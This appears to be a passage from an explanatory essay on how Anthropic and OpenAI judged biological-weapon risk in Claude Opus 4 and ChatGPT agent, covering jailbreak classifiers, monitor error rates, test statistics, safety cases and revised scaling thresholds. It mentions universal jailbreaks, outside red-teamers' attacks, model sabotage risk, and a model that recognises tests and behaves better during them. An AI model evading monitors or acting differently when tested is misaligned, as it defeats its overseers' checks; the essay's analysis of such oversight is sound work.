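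Some evidence suggested that Opus 4 was less dangerous than its scores implied. Everyone in the planning trial made critical mistakes, and the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the 33 questions. Anthropic also didn't know how much a better written plan would help someone who lacked laboratory skills.

Level 3 added classifiers, which are AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers mainly target "universal jailbreaks", prompting techniques that reliably get past a system's safeguards. The company also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and makes the model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its computers.

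The classifiers hinder users when they block a legitimate question, such as one a vaccine researcher might ask. Anthropic called such errors inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It exempts some vetted organisations from some of the blocks. The classifiers also need extra computing, which Anthropic described as moderate.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. In the hiring model, selling with safeguards first and rebutting the presumption later avoided most of the losses from delay. The same approach let Anthropic release Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. After releasing its previous model, the company had decided to have the protections ready for the next one regardless of the test results, which made it easier to be cautious.

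### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, because its earlier models were close to the threshold and the new one was a little better. A series of small improvements could take a model across the threshold without any one of them looking important, much as small losses can add up when each new medical device is compared only with the one before it.

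The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent was better than OpenAI's earlier models at correcting laboratory instructions but scored below the median expert, and it was no better than those models at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered 4 correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with the system and thought it could save a trained researcher days of work, but they also found errors that could set a less experienced person back by months.

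*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. Yet o3 had not received the same safeguards, probably in part because ChatGPT agent is better at finding and combining sources. But if accumulated progress is the reason for caution, no particular model is the obvious one to start with, and OpenAI itself chose where to start.

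OpenAI also gave quizzes about two dangerous biological agents to people without a background in biology. On one quiz, people with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and people without it averaged 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and reasonably concluded that there was no large effect. But given the margins of error, the gain could be as high as about 15 points on the first quiz and 11 on the second. The participants also used the system with early safeguards in place, so the results are better evidence about the protected product than about what the model could do without safeguards.

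A two-stage monitor checks every conversation with ChatGPT agent. One program picks out content about biology, and a second classifies it as dangerous or not. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second program caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to reduce misses.

False alarms may make up a far larger share of blocked conversations in ordinary use, because few people who ask about biology want a weapon. Suppose 100 of a million conversations about biology are dangerous, and the monitor blocks 84 of those and 1% of the others. It would then block about 10,000 harmless conversations. OpenAI planned to reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers access to a less restricted version.

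NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence of danger. According to the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI also lacked such evidence when it put that model's reasoning version in the High class as a precaution.

### How many clean tests it takes

More testing might seem the obvious way to settle such cases, but ruling out a rare failure takes a great many tests. Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of dangerous requests. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p needs enough clean tests to make that chance 5% or less:

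(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One failure would raise the last figure to about 47,000. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be very reassuring, because if people made a million dangerous requests a year, up to 100 could still succeed.

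Trials with people are far too small to rule out danger. If none of 10 people using a model produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Having 30,000 people spend two days each would take 60,000 days of work. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the aviation standard for critical functions such as flight control, which allows at most one failure in a billion hours. Proving that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers also rely on knowing how each part works, but nobody has that knowledge of a large AI model.

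Automated tests are cheaper, and a developer could quickly run 30,000 prompts. But the formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer writes 300 dangerous requests and has a program reword each one in 100 ways. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 100. In practice the wording does matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to prompts made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. The 30,000 tests would therefore be equivalent to between 300 and 30,000 independent tests, and the developer might not know where in that range.

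Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so a safeguard may pass 30,000 ordinary tests and then fail every time against one jailbreak. Levy and Perl's method measures failures under random variation and deliberately leaves out attacks. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, running more tests won't help. Patching a safeguard also changes the system, so earlier clean test results may no longer count.

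### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Since no single test can settle the matter, a developer can combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. OpenAI's account of its biological safeguards can be set out in the same way:

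| Part | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | People can't use the system to cause severe biological harm |
| Argument | An attacker would need its help for weeks or months, and in that time OpenAI would block the answers or ban the attacker |
| Evidence | Specialists' attempts to defeat the safeguards, accuracy tests of the monitors, and a drill in which staff reviewed and banned the testers' accounts |
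| Main weakness | Someone may find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret |

This layout makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. For example, if an attacker could get everything useful in one afternoon, banning their account the next day would achieve nothing, however accurate the monitors were.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards stop people from using that ability. According to a LessWrong post, ChatGPT agent was the first case in which OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing", because the company no longer relied only on the model's lack of ability. A jailbreak does little harm if the model lacks the ability, but it can defeat a safety case that depends on safeguards.

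Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain why the older method doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers specify what an aircraft part should do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A company may also build a product on another firm's model, which that firm can update without notice. The product's safety case could then become out of date without the company knowing.

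### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic has since replaced its fixed levels with a requirement for arguments of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer be able to make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as Level 3 for the threshold that Opus 4 may have reached. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, describes less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall risk, so "cannot rule out" is no longer Anthropic's main test.

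Anthropic's 2025 policy set another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For such a model, Anthropic would have to make a written case on how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. In May 2025, all the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do this work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was also below the threshold, but wrote that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

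Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks later. Under the July version, a model reaches the threshold for automated research only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. This threshold is much harder to reach than the 2025 policy's lower one, which required a model to do the work of one junior employee, although that policy also had a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration in progress.

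Anthropic has given a reason for each of its main changes:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to operate and copy itself without people leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, would not justify Level 3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next level before it develops a model at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels |
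| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risks acceptable whatever competitors do | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | The new wording better matches the danger |
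| July 2026 | A steady pace of progress doesn't meet the research threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Critics say Anthropic has repeatedly retreated from its safety commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company promised in 2023 to define Level 4 before it reached Level 3, then released Opus 4 without a public definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is more sympathetic. It would rather a company admit its limits than maintain promises it won't honour, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse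 to weaken their own commitments.

If the danger hasn't changed, raising a threshold as a model approaches it has the same effect as relabelling the model. The timing of some changes can look suspicious. Anthropic narrowed Level 3 security in the same month that it first applied it. But a company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so timing alone can't show whether the company made a change for convenience or because of what it had learned. Anthropic also made some of its requirements stricter. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and it recommends making an argument against sabotage as soon as sabotage is plausible, which may be well before a model can replace a researcher.

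Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened across the industry without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons. Anthropic publishes one, which is why critics can argue about its changes in detail.

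### Judging one's own model

For both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the developer set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged the results. Singhal objects that this lets a company decide which risks are tolerable for everyone else. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

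The tests may also be poor measures of danger. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic concedes that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying it out, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill.

Outside testers can find faults that a developer missed or had little wish to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute could see the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which an ordinary attacker could not. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. A later Anthropic system card lists testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart. At OpenAI, however,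 an internal group still decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Published reports also let readers check a company's reasoning. For example, they can work out from Anthropic's figures that its planning trial could never have reached the upper limit. But companies choose what to report. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of how much its model helped people with a dangerous task. OpenAI published its quiz study the same month. Anthropic keeps some biological thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, and shares its full assessment only with outside testing partners.

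Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. Anthropic requires itself to get an outside review of a risk report only if a model has reached the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The company judges whether the model has reached the threshold, so its own judgement can determine whether an outside review is required. The trust can also request a review.

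Levy and Perl suggest separating these roles. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions, and a statistical test would show whether the system met that standard. This is less than licensing by a public agency, but it would prevent a developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results. It would work best for failures that testers can sample, such as a car's braking system missing an obstacle, and much less well for a rare attack by a determined person.

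Public enforcement can also make companies less willing to be precise. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising "appropriate" testing instead of a named test before every release, because breaking the vaguer promise is much harder to prove.

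Anthropic and OpenAI accepted burdens they might have avoided, even though they were judging their own models. But both companies had the safeguards ready, so neither had to choose between caution and releasing its product. The decision would be harder if a company could not rule out a danger and had no adequate safeguard against it. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in that situation if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. If rivals with weaker safeguards are close behind, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.
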